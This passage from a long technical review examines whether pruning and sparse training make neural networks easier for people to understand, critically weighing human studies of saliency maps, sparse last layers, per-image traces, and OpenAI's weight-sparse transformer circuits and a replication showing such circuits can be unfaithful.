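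The lead at rate 2 is small, but larger than chance would usually produce if the answers were independent. It is the study's best evidence that people prefer maps from a mildly pruned network, and the next round should have confirmed it.

The second round collected 15,000 answers and used a finer scale, from −2 for "clearly less reasonable" to +2 for "clearly more reasonable". It compared rates 1 (no pruning), 2, 4 and 8 in every pair. Each network's "explainability index" is its average score across comparisons with the other three. The table gives these scores and the results of the naming test that followed.

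| Compression rate | Explainability index (−2 to +2) | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unpruned) | −0.0168 | 85.84% | 4.36% | 9.80% |
| 2 | 0.0071 | 86.40% | 4.64% | 8.96% |
| 4 | −0.0055 | 82.08% | 5.36% | 12.56% |
| 8 | 0.0152 | 81.20% | 5.36% | 13.44% |
| 32 | not tested | 81.32% | 4.48% | 14.20% |

The indices run from −0.0168 to 0.0152, a range of less than 1 per cent of the scale's length. In the direct comparison, the network pruned at rate 2 led the unpruned network by an average of 0.0128. Over 2,500 answers, that is a total of 32 points, so the lead would vanish if 32 answers had each moved one step toward the unpruned network. In the first round, the equivalent lead was about 0.04 on a scale half as long. The second round therefore gives little support to the first round's result.

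The spread of the answers suggests that chance alone would typically move each of these averages by about 0.02. The largest gap, 0.0272 between the unpruned network and rate 8, is only slightly bigger. None of the six comparisons shows a clear preference.

Participants also barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.086 overall and 0.049 for the comparison between the unpruned network and rate 2. The answers on each task were less spread out than if people had used all five options equally, which Merkle and colleagues interpret as some agreement. But people who mostly choose the middle options will also produce a narrow spread, even if they don't agree.

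Merkle and colleagues note that the preferences are not transitive. Rate 8 beat the unpruned network by a wider margin than rate 2 did, yet lost narrowly to rate 2 in a direct comparison. The margins are inconsistent, and the index ranks rate 8 first although rate 2 won all three of its comparisons. The winners alone form a consistent order (2, then 8, then 4, then unpruned), but this is weak support for mild pruning, because if coin tosses decided the six comparisons, the winners would still form some consistent order 37.5 per cent of the time.

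### What can people recognise?

In the third round, Merkle and colleagues hid 90 per cent of each photograph, leaving only the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Participants chose one of the ten classes or said that they didn't know. Five people answered each of 2,500 tasks, one for each combination of 500 photographs and five networks, which gives 12,500 answers. The paper gives 7,500, but only 12,500 fits its total of 37,500.

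Agreement was much higher here, at 0.76, as one would expect for a question with a right answer. People named 85.84 per cent of the images correctly with the unpruned network's maps and 86.40 per cent at rate 2. That is a difference of 14 answers out of 2,500 for each network, which could easily be due to chance. Wrong answers also rose by seven, because "don't know" answers fell by 21.

The decline at higher rates is more convincing. At each of the three rates from 4 onwards, people's accuracy in naming images was about 4 to 5 percentage points lower than with the unpruned network. Some caution is still necessary, because five answers about the same image provide less information than answers about five different images.

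Results differed widely between classes, which the averages do not show. The share of correct answers for parachutes fell from 88.0 per cent to 80.4 at rate 2 and 71.2 at rate 4, while the share for dogs rose from 90.0 to 97.2 per cent at rate 8. Parachutes were also the class in which Suwal and colleagues saw visual patterns become less distinct with pruning.

A map that helps people name the object may not be a better explanation. In one photograph of a person using a chainsaw, the unpruned network's map showed mostly the person's pose and a tree, and only one of five people named the chainsaw. The maps at rates 2 and 4 showed more of the chainsaw. Four people named it at rate 2 and all five did at rate 4, but nobody did at rates 8 and 32.

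If the unpruned network really relied on the pose and the tree, its map was accurate, but it still fails the naming test. Cassano and colleagues' outline score similarly penalised maps of scales and netting. The naming test mainly measures whether a network relies on the same parts of a photograph as a person would.

### Is there a sweet spot?

Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning improves both explainability and the network's accuracy, and suggest that pruning might be a "jack of all trades". They base this on rate 2, where the index, the naming score and the network's accuracy were all higher than without pruning. However, the gains in the index and the naming score are too small to distinguish from no gain. At higher rates the two tests gave conflicting results, as the index was highest at rate 8, where the naming score was lowest.

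Retraining could also explain any real gain. Merkle and colleagues retrained each pruned network until it stopped improving, but did not compare it with an unpruned copy that had the same extra training. Extra training alone made von Rad and Seuffert's GoogLeNet more accurate. It could also change which parts of a photograph a network uses, which would change the maps that people see. Comparing several networks trained separately at each pruning rate would show how much the maps vary by chance.

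In the study, removing half the weights in the convolutional layers did not noticeably harm people's ratings of the maps or their ability to recognise what the maps showed, while stronger pruning made recognition somewhat harder. This offers some reassurance to an engineer who needs a smaller network, but it is weak evidence for pruning a network in order to explain it.

Participants in the study did not have to predict the network's output or catch its mistakes. The first round used only images that all the networks classified correctly, and it gave participants the correct class. In a harder test, participants would see maps for some photographs, including ones the network gets wrong, and then predict its answers for new ones. If they did better with maps from the pruned network than with maps from an equally retrained unpruned one, pruning would have helped them understand something about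 the network.

### People and other compressed models

Much of the newer work on pruning still measures explanations without asking anyone to use them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed attention layers from language models and calculated that explanations could become less faithful. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) converted neural networks that control simulated machines into decision trees, then pruned the trees. For a simulated moon lander, a tree with 1,024 leaves (end points) scored 236.5 on average, and a pruned tree with 32 leaves scored 206.4.

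A person could plausibly read a tree with 32 leaves. But Ringer and Tokic measured interpretability only by the number of leaves, and they say user studies are still necessary.

Two recent studies did ask people about models made smaller by methods other than pruning. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) used distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small models answered multiple-choice questions and explained their answers. Each of 117 people then rated 12 explanations for qualities such as plausibility, clarity and completeness.

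Hendriks and colleagues compared four methods of training the small models. The highest-rated method used explanations that the large model had criticised and rewritten. It scored 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the lowest-rated method, which scored 4.04. But among the larger of the small models, its answers were about two percentage points less accurate than those from the same training with the original explanations. The length of an explanation had no measurable effect on its rating.

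These results can't show whether compression helps or harms, because participants saw no explanations from the large model. They also saw explanations only for correct answers, so they had no chance to spot an error. The study therefore couldn't test whether an explanation sounds equally good beside a wrong answer, which would be a serious problem.

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, compared compressed language models with the originals. They used quantization, which keeps all of a model's weights but stores each one less precisely, for example in 4 or 8 bits. In the study, 48 people rated the models' explanations of their own answers about how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Ratings of trustworthiness and coherence were up to 8.5 per cent lower for the quantized models. The drop was only 1.3 per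 cent for one type of explanation, a small edit to the text that should change the model's answer.

Participants agreed with one another far more than Merkle and colleagues' participants did when comparing heat maps. Krippendorff's α was 0.71 for ordinary written explanations and 0.64 for the edits. The ratings are therefore more informative, but they still measure how the explanations read, not whether they are faithful.

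Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness separately by computer and found that it usually fell only slightly. But their two measures for ordinary written explanations could disagree sharply. When a 14-billion-parameter model was compressed to 4 bits per weight, the first measure fell from 90.0 to 41.8 per cent, while the second rose from 0.82 to 0.90.

Wang and colleagues also tried using language models in place of human raters. The models generally agreed with each other, especially about coherence, but their ratings correlated only weakly with people's, and sometimes negatively, so their agreement was not evidence that they could predict human ratings. The researchers suggest that the models may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length, and missed subtler differences that people noticed.

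## Pruning designed for a human reader

Ordinary pruning removes what a network can do without, and researchers find out afterwards whether this helps people understand it. A few groups have instead chosen what to remove so that the network, or some part of it, becomes easier to understand. The two approaches can look similar. *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis* (2025), for example, uses explanation methods to score neurons, but its aim is to make the model more efficient rather than easier to understand.

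### Filters that others can replace

Someone who wants to know what a layer of an image network detects usually looks at its filters one by one, so duplicates waste their time. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, wanted to leave fewer filters to look at without losing variety. Their method takes a trained network and scores each filter by its classification accuracy reduction, or CAR:

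CAR of a filter = accuracy of the network − accuracy without that filter

The program removes the filter with the lowest score, recalculates the scores of the remaining filters, and repeats until accuracy has fallen as far as the user allows. It works on one layer at a time and can retrain the network briefly after each removal. The output is an ordinary network with fewer filters.

Recalculating the scores after each removal helps preserve a variety of filters. Suppose a layer has two filters for diagonal stripes, and removing either one alone doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, but removing both reduces it by three percentage points. Both filters start with a score of 0. Once the program removes one, the other's score rises to 3, so it will probably stay. A program that scored the filters only once could delete both. However, each round took about 45 minutes on the first layer of AlexNet,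 or 72 hours for all 96 filters.

With retraining, Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed 103 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer before accuracy fell from 57 to 54 per cent. They sorted the filters by hand into 20 groups with similar patterns and found that the method tended to keep at least one filter from each group. The method removed none of the 14 filters for diagonal patterns and only one of the nine for curves. In the third layer, it removed four of the eight filters for dog heads.

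Colour filters made up 15 of the first 20 filters removed from the first layer and 14 of the first 20 from the second. Abbasi-Asl and Yu describe these filters as redundant and conclude that shape matters more than colour for recognising objects. But a filter can also score low because its function, though unique, rarely affects accuracy. Someone who studied only the pruned network would never learn that the original had performed that function. Average accuracy also hides uneven losses across classes. After the second layer was pruned, about half of the 1,000 classes had lost more than three percentage points of accuracy.

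No outside readers took part. The researchers sorted the filters themselves, and their picture of the second layer shows 11 of the 20 groups and only 21 of the 103 removed filters. The abstract mentions "an order of magnitude fewer filters", but 153 of the 256 remained, which would save someone studying this layer about two fifths of the work. The researchers achieved savings of the size quoted in storage, after adding ordinary weight pruning and coding.

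A variant of the score, which measures the loss of accuracy separately for each class, may be more useful to readers. It lets them label a filter in words, based on the classes that most depend on it. Abbasi-Asl and Yu illustrate this with three filters. Removing one in the fifth layer most reduced accuracy on classes with smooth curves, such as steep arch bridges and soup bowls. Another mattered most for long tools and instruments, such as oboes and banjos. Unlike the names from network dissection, these labels reflect what the network uses a filter for.

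### Predicting what a change will do

People who want to correct a network need to know what will happen if they alter it. Kimura and Tanaka (2020), in *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, include "human predictability" in their definition of interpretability. A model has high human predictability if a person can easily predict how its output will change when someone changes the model. In forward simulation, by contrast, a person predicts an unchanged model's output on new inputs.

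Kimura and Tanaka explain the idea with curves between x = −1 and x = 1. One way to write a curve is as a sum of waves, such as cos(πx) and cos(2πx), each with its own coefficient. Raising the coefficient of cos(2πx) adds more of that wave and leaves the other waves and the curve's average unchanged. Another way is as a sum of powers, such as x² and x⁴. Raising the coefficient of x⁴ by 1 lifts the curve's average by 0.2 and bends the curve much as extra x² would, so the effects of the two terms are hard to tell apart. Kimura and Tanaka rank Legendre polynomials between waves and powers, because they don't overlap with one another but few people can picture them. To be predictable, parts therefore need to be both separate from one another and familiar to the reader.

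The network recognises 40 attributes of faces, such as smiling or black hair, using 128 channels that each produce a map of the photograph. After training, a program finds the pairs of channels that most closely rise and fall together across the training photographs, and removes one channel from each pair. The paper is inconsistent about whether this is the channel with the smaller or the larger weights. The reasoning is that removing a duplicate should change little, so a person can predict the result.

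As Kimura and Tanaka removed more channels, accuracy fell more slowly with their method than with random removal. This is a proxy test, and random removal is an easy method to beat. They don't report an experiment that tests their definition, in which people would learn which channel will be removed and predict which attributes will suffer.

Deleting a duplicate neuron can also damage a network. The two identical neurons added earlier to the photograph network have outgoing weights of 5 and −5, so they cancel each other. Correlation would identify the pair, but deleting only one would leave the other's contribution uncancelled and badly distort the output. Abbasi-Asl and Yu's method would keep both, because its score measures the damage from deleting either one. A safer program would add the deleted neuron's outgoing weight to the other's. Here the sum is 0, so both neurons could be deleted.

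### A last layer that people can read

An image classifier typically ends with a layer that scores each class by a weighted sum of the features from the layers below. In ResNet-50, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, this layer has about two million weights. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) keep the features unchanged and replace this layer with one in which each class depends on only a few of them.

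Their method needs a trained network and labelled examples. It runs the examples through the network, records the features, and fits new weights that predict the labels from them. Instead of deleting small weights from the old layer, it uses a standard statistical method called the elastic net. For predicting a number y, the elastic net minimises

(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ ½(1 − α) ‖β‖₂² + α ‖β‖₁ ]

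where X holds the features of the N examples, β the weights and β₀ a constant. The first part measures the errors. The second charges for the weights, through the sum of their squares, ‖β‖₂², and the sum of their absolute values, ‖β‖₁. The price is λ, and α sets the balance between the two charges. Wong and colleagues use the corresponding version for classification.

The penalty on absolute values makes some weights exactly zero. Suppose α is 1, λ is 0.1, and two uncorrelated, standardized features would have weights of 0.5 and 0.05 without any penalty. The elastic net moves each weight towards zero by 0.1, or to zero if the weight is smaller than that, which gives 0.4 and 0. A penalty on squares alone would shrink both weights but leave neither at zero. Solving the problem for many values of λ gives a series of layers, from empty to dense, and the user picks one that is sparse and accurate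 enough.

With about 20 features per class, the sparse layer reached 72.24 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.03 for the original dense layer. Wong and colleagues then tested how well the ten features with the largest weights for each class represent each layer. Using only those features, the sparse layer still reached 69.78 per cent and the dense one 58.46. Without them, the sparse layer fell to 10.84 per cent, but the dense one reached 55.22. Someone who reads ten features per class has therefore covered most of what the sparse layer relies on, but in the dense layer they have missed features that together classify almost as accurately as those ten.

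### Guessing the network's choice

Wong and colleagues also tested people on Mechanical Turk. In each task, participants saw five of the features that the last layer uses for one class, without being told the class. Each feature was shown as a picture generated to activate it strongly, along with its weight. Participants then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the network assigned the highest probability for that class.

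| Tasks | Dense last layer | Sparse last layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61% correct | 63.02% correct |
| Correct photograph shows the hidden class | 44.02% | 72.22% |
| Correct photograph shows another class | 30.64% | 57.33% |

Guessing would give 33.33 per cent, so people learned almost nothing useful from the dense layer. They did well with the sparse layer even when the network's top choice was not the hidden class, so recognising that class does not fully explain their success. For last layers, this is the human evidence that Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for before treating sparsity as a sign of interpretability.

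The task was easier than predicting one label out of 1,000. One photograph came from the top 0.01 per cent by the network's probability for the hidden class, and the other two ranked well below it. The network had also been trained to resist deliberately misleading images, which makes generated pictures of features clearer. Its sparse layer used about 39 features per class and was right on 57.65 per cent of images. Five features are a much larger share of 39 than of 2,048, so the experiment can't show whether people did better because they saw more of the features or because the sparse layer had selected better ones.

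Sparse layers also helped to find faults. The developers of one language model that detects toxic comments had trained it not to treat the names of religions and other groups as signs of toxicity. The features in its sparse layer suggested that the model now treated such words as evidence against toxicity. Wong and colleagues checked by adding "christianity" to toxic comments. This changed the label to non-toxic 74.4 per cent of the time in the sparse version and 62.2 per cent of the time in the original model, so the original had the fault too, but to a lesser degree.

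### Five features per class

An explanation with twenty features is still long, and simply requiring fewer lowers accuracy a lot. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) limited Wong and colleagues' solver to five features per class, and its ImageNet accuracy was 58.0 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for a dense layer. Their own method reached 74.2 per cent with five features per class. Every weight in its last layer is 0 or 1, so a class's score is the sum of its five features.

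All classes draw their features from a shared pool of 50. This allows 2,118,760 sets of five, enough to give each of 1,000 classes its own. An optimisation program chooses the pool and the sets together, rewarding features that go with their assigned classes and penalising features that resemble each other. Norrenbrock and colleagues then retrain the rest of the network with the sets fixed, so that the features adapt to them. An older method that uses Wong and colleagues' solver but also retrains the features reaches 72.7 per cent, so retraining seems to account for most of the gain.

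The small pool of features keeps the explanations from becoming circular. With enough features, each class can have its own detector, and the explanation is then only that the photograph shows a Rottweiler because the Rottweiler detector responded. With 50 features, each must be shared by 100 classes on average. One network in the paper distinguishes Rottweilers from Dobermans only by a feature for the head. A reader could predict that it will confuse the two breeds when the head is out of sight, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show a photograph in which it does.

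A follow-up, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), deals with uncertain cases. It makes more pairs of similar classes differ in exactly one feature. For a single photograph, it lists the features from strongest to weakest and can stop before narrowing the answer to a single class. If a bronzed cowbird's red eye is hard to see, the method detects the features of black birds but not the red eye that would identify the species, so it returns a group of black birds that includes the right species.

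The main evidence for both methods comes from computed measures, such as how evenly a feature's activity spreads over classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues call measuring interpretability an unsolved problem. Five yes-or-no features should be easier to follow than 20 weighted ones, but they would not necessarily raise the 63 per cent in the guessing task, because that also depends on whether people can tell what each feature means.

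### A trace of one decision

In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) object that a network with a retrained last layer is no longer the network people wanted to explain. Their method leaves the original unchanged and prunes a copy for a single photograph. They call the pruned copy a trace.

The program first makes variants of the photograph by cropping it, hiding patches and changing its colours. It runs them through the network and records the inputs X and outputs Y of each layer. For each layer, it then looks for new weights W that minimise

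‖WX − Y‖², with at most k weights other than zero

The pruned layer must give nearly the same outputs as before, but only for variants of this photograph. The user then applies a saliency or visualisation method to the trace instead of the full network. Pruning takes about 16 minutes per photograph with the most precise solver, and about three seconds with one that processes many photographs together.

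This kind of pruning can separate meanings that ordinary pruning has to keep together. For example, the earlier neuron adds up inputs for cats, cars and dogs with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. For a photograph of a car, the cat input stays at zero in every variant, so the program can delete the cat weight, the largest of the three, without changing the neuron's output, and it needs to keep only the car weight. For a photograph of a cat, it would keep the cat weight and delete the car weight.

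Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested saliency maps against a known cause by training a ResNet-50 to give a particular label to photographs containing a certain emoji. If a heart emoji makes the network label a fox as a goose, a good map should highlight the heart. They measured how often a map ranks a pixel of the emoji above a pixel from elsewhere. The average over ten ways of making maps was 91.01 per cent with the full network, 91.50 with Wong and colleagues' sparse layer, and 96.55 with traces.

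The researchers had also used planted emoji to decide how much to prune, so a second test with ordinary photographs was important. This test adds pixels to a blank image in the order a map ranks them and records how quickly the original network's confidence recovers. With the faster solver, eight of the ten methods improved, but LIME, which had the best score with the full network (73.19), fell to 65.42. Because the test measures the original network's confidence, the fragility of pruned networks can't distort the results the way it distorted those of Zhang's deletion test.

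In a study, 24 volunteers completed 746 tasks about photographs that the network had misclassified. Each task showed a generated picture of what activates the neuron for either the correct class or the predicted one, without naming the class. The volunteers decided which of two marked regions in the photograph activated that neuron, or said they couldn't tell. They chose the correct region 69.8 per cent of the time when the picture came from a trace, and 56.7 per cent when it came from the full network.

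Some of this gain came from people being more willing to answer, since "can't tell" answers fell from 22.9 to 12.6 per cent. If half of the people who gave that answer would have guessed right, the lead shrinks from 13 points to 8. The "correct" region was the one that Score-CAM, a saliency method, produced for the full network. The study therefore shows that traces help people agree with Score-CAM, which is good evidence only if Score-CAM is accurate for that network.

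### What stays unread

A sparse last layer with 20 features per class has about 20,000 weights, which a person could read in under six hours at one per second. The part of ResNet-50 that computes the features has another 23.5 million, which would take more than 800 eight-hour days at the same rate. Someone who reads only the last layer knows which features the network added up, but relies on generated pictures or sample images to know what those features are.

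This reliance can mislead even when the last layer is very simple. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained one of the five-feature networks on photographs of both birds and cars. Many features served both bird and car classes, although birds and cars have little in common except colour. A reader who named one of these features after a bird's wing could still read the last layer easily, but would misunderstand how the network classifies every car that depends on that feature.

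Their remedy compares which neurons below the last layer are on when a feature responds, and splits the feature into two or more if these patterns fall into separate groups. In the mixed network, this separated birds from cars completely. The main test again uses no people. The network outputs a set of labels large enough to include the right one at a guaranteed rate, and a split that removes false evidence should make the sets smaller. On ImageNet, at a rate of 88 per cent, the sets shrank to 66 per cent of their former size. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose this measure because networks may use concepts that people have no words for. It can therefore show that a split reflects a distinction the network makes, but not that a person could name either half.

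A trace covers every layer, but only for one photograph. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues say it is not designed to show all the concepts that activate a neuron or the circuit behind them. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, someone who saw only the trace for a car would call it a car detector and be surprised when it responded to a cat. The researchers suggest combining their method with a program that groups similar photographs, which might reveal both meanings, but leave this to future work. They also say that more evidence is needed for their explanation that the method works by separating a neuron's meanings.

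## Training networks with few connections so that people can read them

Wong and colleagues rebuilt only a network's last layer, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues simplified a network for one photograph at a time. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make whole networks readable by training language models whose weights are nearly all zero.

Pruning usually starts from a trained dense model, which uses nearly all its possible connections. By then the network may have spread its concepts over many neurons, and pruning has to preserve much of that arrangement to preserve accuracy. This could be why pruning made the weights of Zhang's vision transformers more modular without making their circuits smaller. Training a network with few connections favors storing each concept in fewer neurons. Every later neuron that uses a concept needs 50 weights to read it if it is spread over 50 neurons, but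 only one if it is stored in a single neuron.

The researchers can also add neurons to such a network without adding connections, whereas ordinary pruning never adds neurons. Superposition saves neurons by making concepts share them, so it is less necessary when a network has neurons to spare.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, typically have eight layers, and learned to predict Python code. Training proceeds as usual, except that after every update a program zeroes all but the largest weights in each table, measured by absolute value. Suppose an update produces the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, and the limit is two nonzero weights. The program keeps 0.9 and −0.7 and zeroes the others. The training algorithm still calculates an update for every zeroed weight, so a connection can return if its next update is large enough. In ordinary pruning, a deleted weight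 usually stays deleted.

The limit on nonzero weights tightens gradually over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes neurons with a few dozen connections each, compared with thousands in a dense model. Gao and colleagues also limit activations, allowing only a quarter to be nonzero at most points in the network. They keep one dense table, which scores each possible next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to explain, and without it the sparse weights would have to store common pairs of tokens.

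### A mask for each task

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string of text with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node in the circuit is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel. The residual channels are a list of numbers that runs through the whole network, and each component reads from it and adds to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

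The search leaves the weights unchanged and learns a mask, a list of switches with one for each node. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. The search minimises the task loss plus a fixed penalty for each node left on, as Zhang's later search also does. Each switch is either on or off, so a tiny change to the number that controls it usually has no effect, and ordinary training would get no signal about which way to adjust that number. The researchers therefore calculate the updates as if each switch moved smoothly between off and on. They compare circuits at a fixed task loss, usually 0.15. A model that gave the right token the same probability every time would reach that loss at about 86 per cent.

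At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code about equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task. So the circuits were both sufficient and necessary, at least by this test.

Part of the 16-fold reduction follows from how Gao and colleagues built the model. Their main score counts edges, and any group of nodes in a sparse model has few edges between them. But having fewer edges still helps a reader, who has to follow each one.

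Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making it wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, improved both.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model reads an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it as one token. Two neurons in the first layer process this token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

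An attention head in a later layer does the rest. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position so far, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and adds up the positions' values in those shares. Here the detector supplies the key and the type supplies the value. Suppose the text is an opening double quotation mark followed by two words, the query is 6, and the keys are 1, 0 and 0. The products are 6, 0 and 0, which give the quotation mark a share of

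e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.995

If the type is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.995, and the model closes the string with a double mark. After a single mark it would output −0.995. (These numbers are illustrative, but the steps are the model's.)

The query in the real circuit hardly varies. Gao and colleagues checked this by replacing it with a constant on all their training data, which did far less damage than setting it to zero. They also looked at what the circuit's nodes do outside the task. Throughout the training data, one node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it is unusually clean, and some other nodes have more than one meaning.

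The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. A person could check all 41, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could have understood this circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first.

### How it counts brackets, and when it fails

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is a list inside a list. The circuit counts open brackets in a crude way:

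1. A channel is active at each opening bracket.
2. An attention head gives every token about the same share of attention, so it calculates the average of that channel over the whole text. The result serves as a measure of depth.
3. A second head compares the depth with a threshold. If the depth is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model gets both right. But after 20 tokens the nested list's average falls to 0.1, so the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket.

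Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full, unpruned model. The mistakes varied with the size of the depth signal, as they should if the explanation is correct. They also predicted that unmatched brackets earlier in the text would have the opposite effect, and a code comment containing such brackets did make the model write two closing brackets after a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

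These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because people used an explanation to correctly predict what a network would do on inputs they had not yet tried. However, they had spent about a day on the circuit, and the paper does not test whether an outsider could make the same predictions from the diagram.

The diagram, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is also simpler than the network. The researchers made it by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. They warn that this kind of merging can hide superposition, though they think it was harmless here.

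The third circuit they studied tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name appears again, another head uses the copy to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers give this as their best, but incomplete, understanding of the circuit.

The team had picked all three circuits because they looked simple.

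### The cost of few connections

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability, mainly because AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Scattered nonzero weights don't fill the blocks, so most of the fast hardware is wasted. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but say that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

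In a forum note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost". He writes that the team accepts the downside of having to train new models because the circuits are so clean. The team does not expect anyone to train a leading model this way. In its announcement, it says it aims for a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

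Even that is far off, since the researchers have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. A larger model would also do things harder to explain than closing a string. Replying to the announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers partly concede the point, since they expect extremely large circuits for complex behaviour and suggest that AI systems may have to help read them. (One automated method, in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, could explain 17 to 35 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in dense ones.) The researchers also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks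 in ways that have no simple description, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected.

Limiting how many neurons are active, rather than how many connections exist, may also produce small circuits. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small model on children's stories with only 8 neurons active per layer at a time. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction.

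### Bridges to a dense model

A readable model would be more useful if it could help explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, connected by translators called bridges. Before each attention component and each block of neurons, one part of the bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back.

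Training penalises errors in this translation. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and penalises them if their output differs from the dense model's. The sparse model therefore has to pass on information that the dense model can use at the same stage of the calculation.

To test a bridge, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They had already found a channel in the sparse model that indicated the type of mark. They calculated the change needed for this channel to indicate a single mark, translated that change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as if the line had begun with "while", but the effect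 was weaker.

These results, which the paper describes as preliminary, suggest that a channel found in the readable model corresponds to something the dense model also uses. They don't show that the dense model determines the type of quotation mark by the same steps.

Another approach retrains an existing model to use fewer connections in its attention component. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared GPT-2 before and after such training. The attention patterns that mattered for two tasks overlapped between the two versions more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent. The paper presents this limited overlap as a success, because the training is meant to reorganise the computation into something simpler. It is a drawback for someone who wants to understand the original GPT-2, since the explanation describes a different model.

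### A replication, and circuits that mislead

The circuits may also differ from what the sparse model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) reported a replication with small two-layer models trained on short stories, using three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, and deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark.

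The main result mostly held up. In both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. In the question task, two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes rather than edges, so the smaller circuits are not just a side effect of having fewer connections. The comparison is rough because the models did not all have the same number of nonzero weights. The circuits also looked interpretable.

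Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet a mask with about 30 nodes followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The higher number for the nonsense task is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a very small circuit.

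Even on sensible tasks, the circuits worked differently from the full models:

| Part of the model | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention when choosing "he" or "she" | Spread evenly over all words | Mostly on the name |
| A node in the first layer | Negative for female names | Positive for male names |
| A node in the second layer, at the last word | Depends on the gender of the first name | Does not depend on the first name |
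| Another node in the second layer | Detects questions | Does not detect questions |

The first row shows how a circuit can leave out an important step. The full model locates the name and copies its gender. The circuit cannot locate specific words, so it averages over all of them, which works only because the nodes it kept are almost inactive except on names. A person who studied the circuit could understand it fully but would wrongly conclude that the model does not need to locate the name.

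The most worrying result concerns sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori ran the search only on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. In these sentences, a model can choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. When both people are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". On same-gender sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the required loss, and many of those found the second rule.

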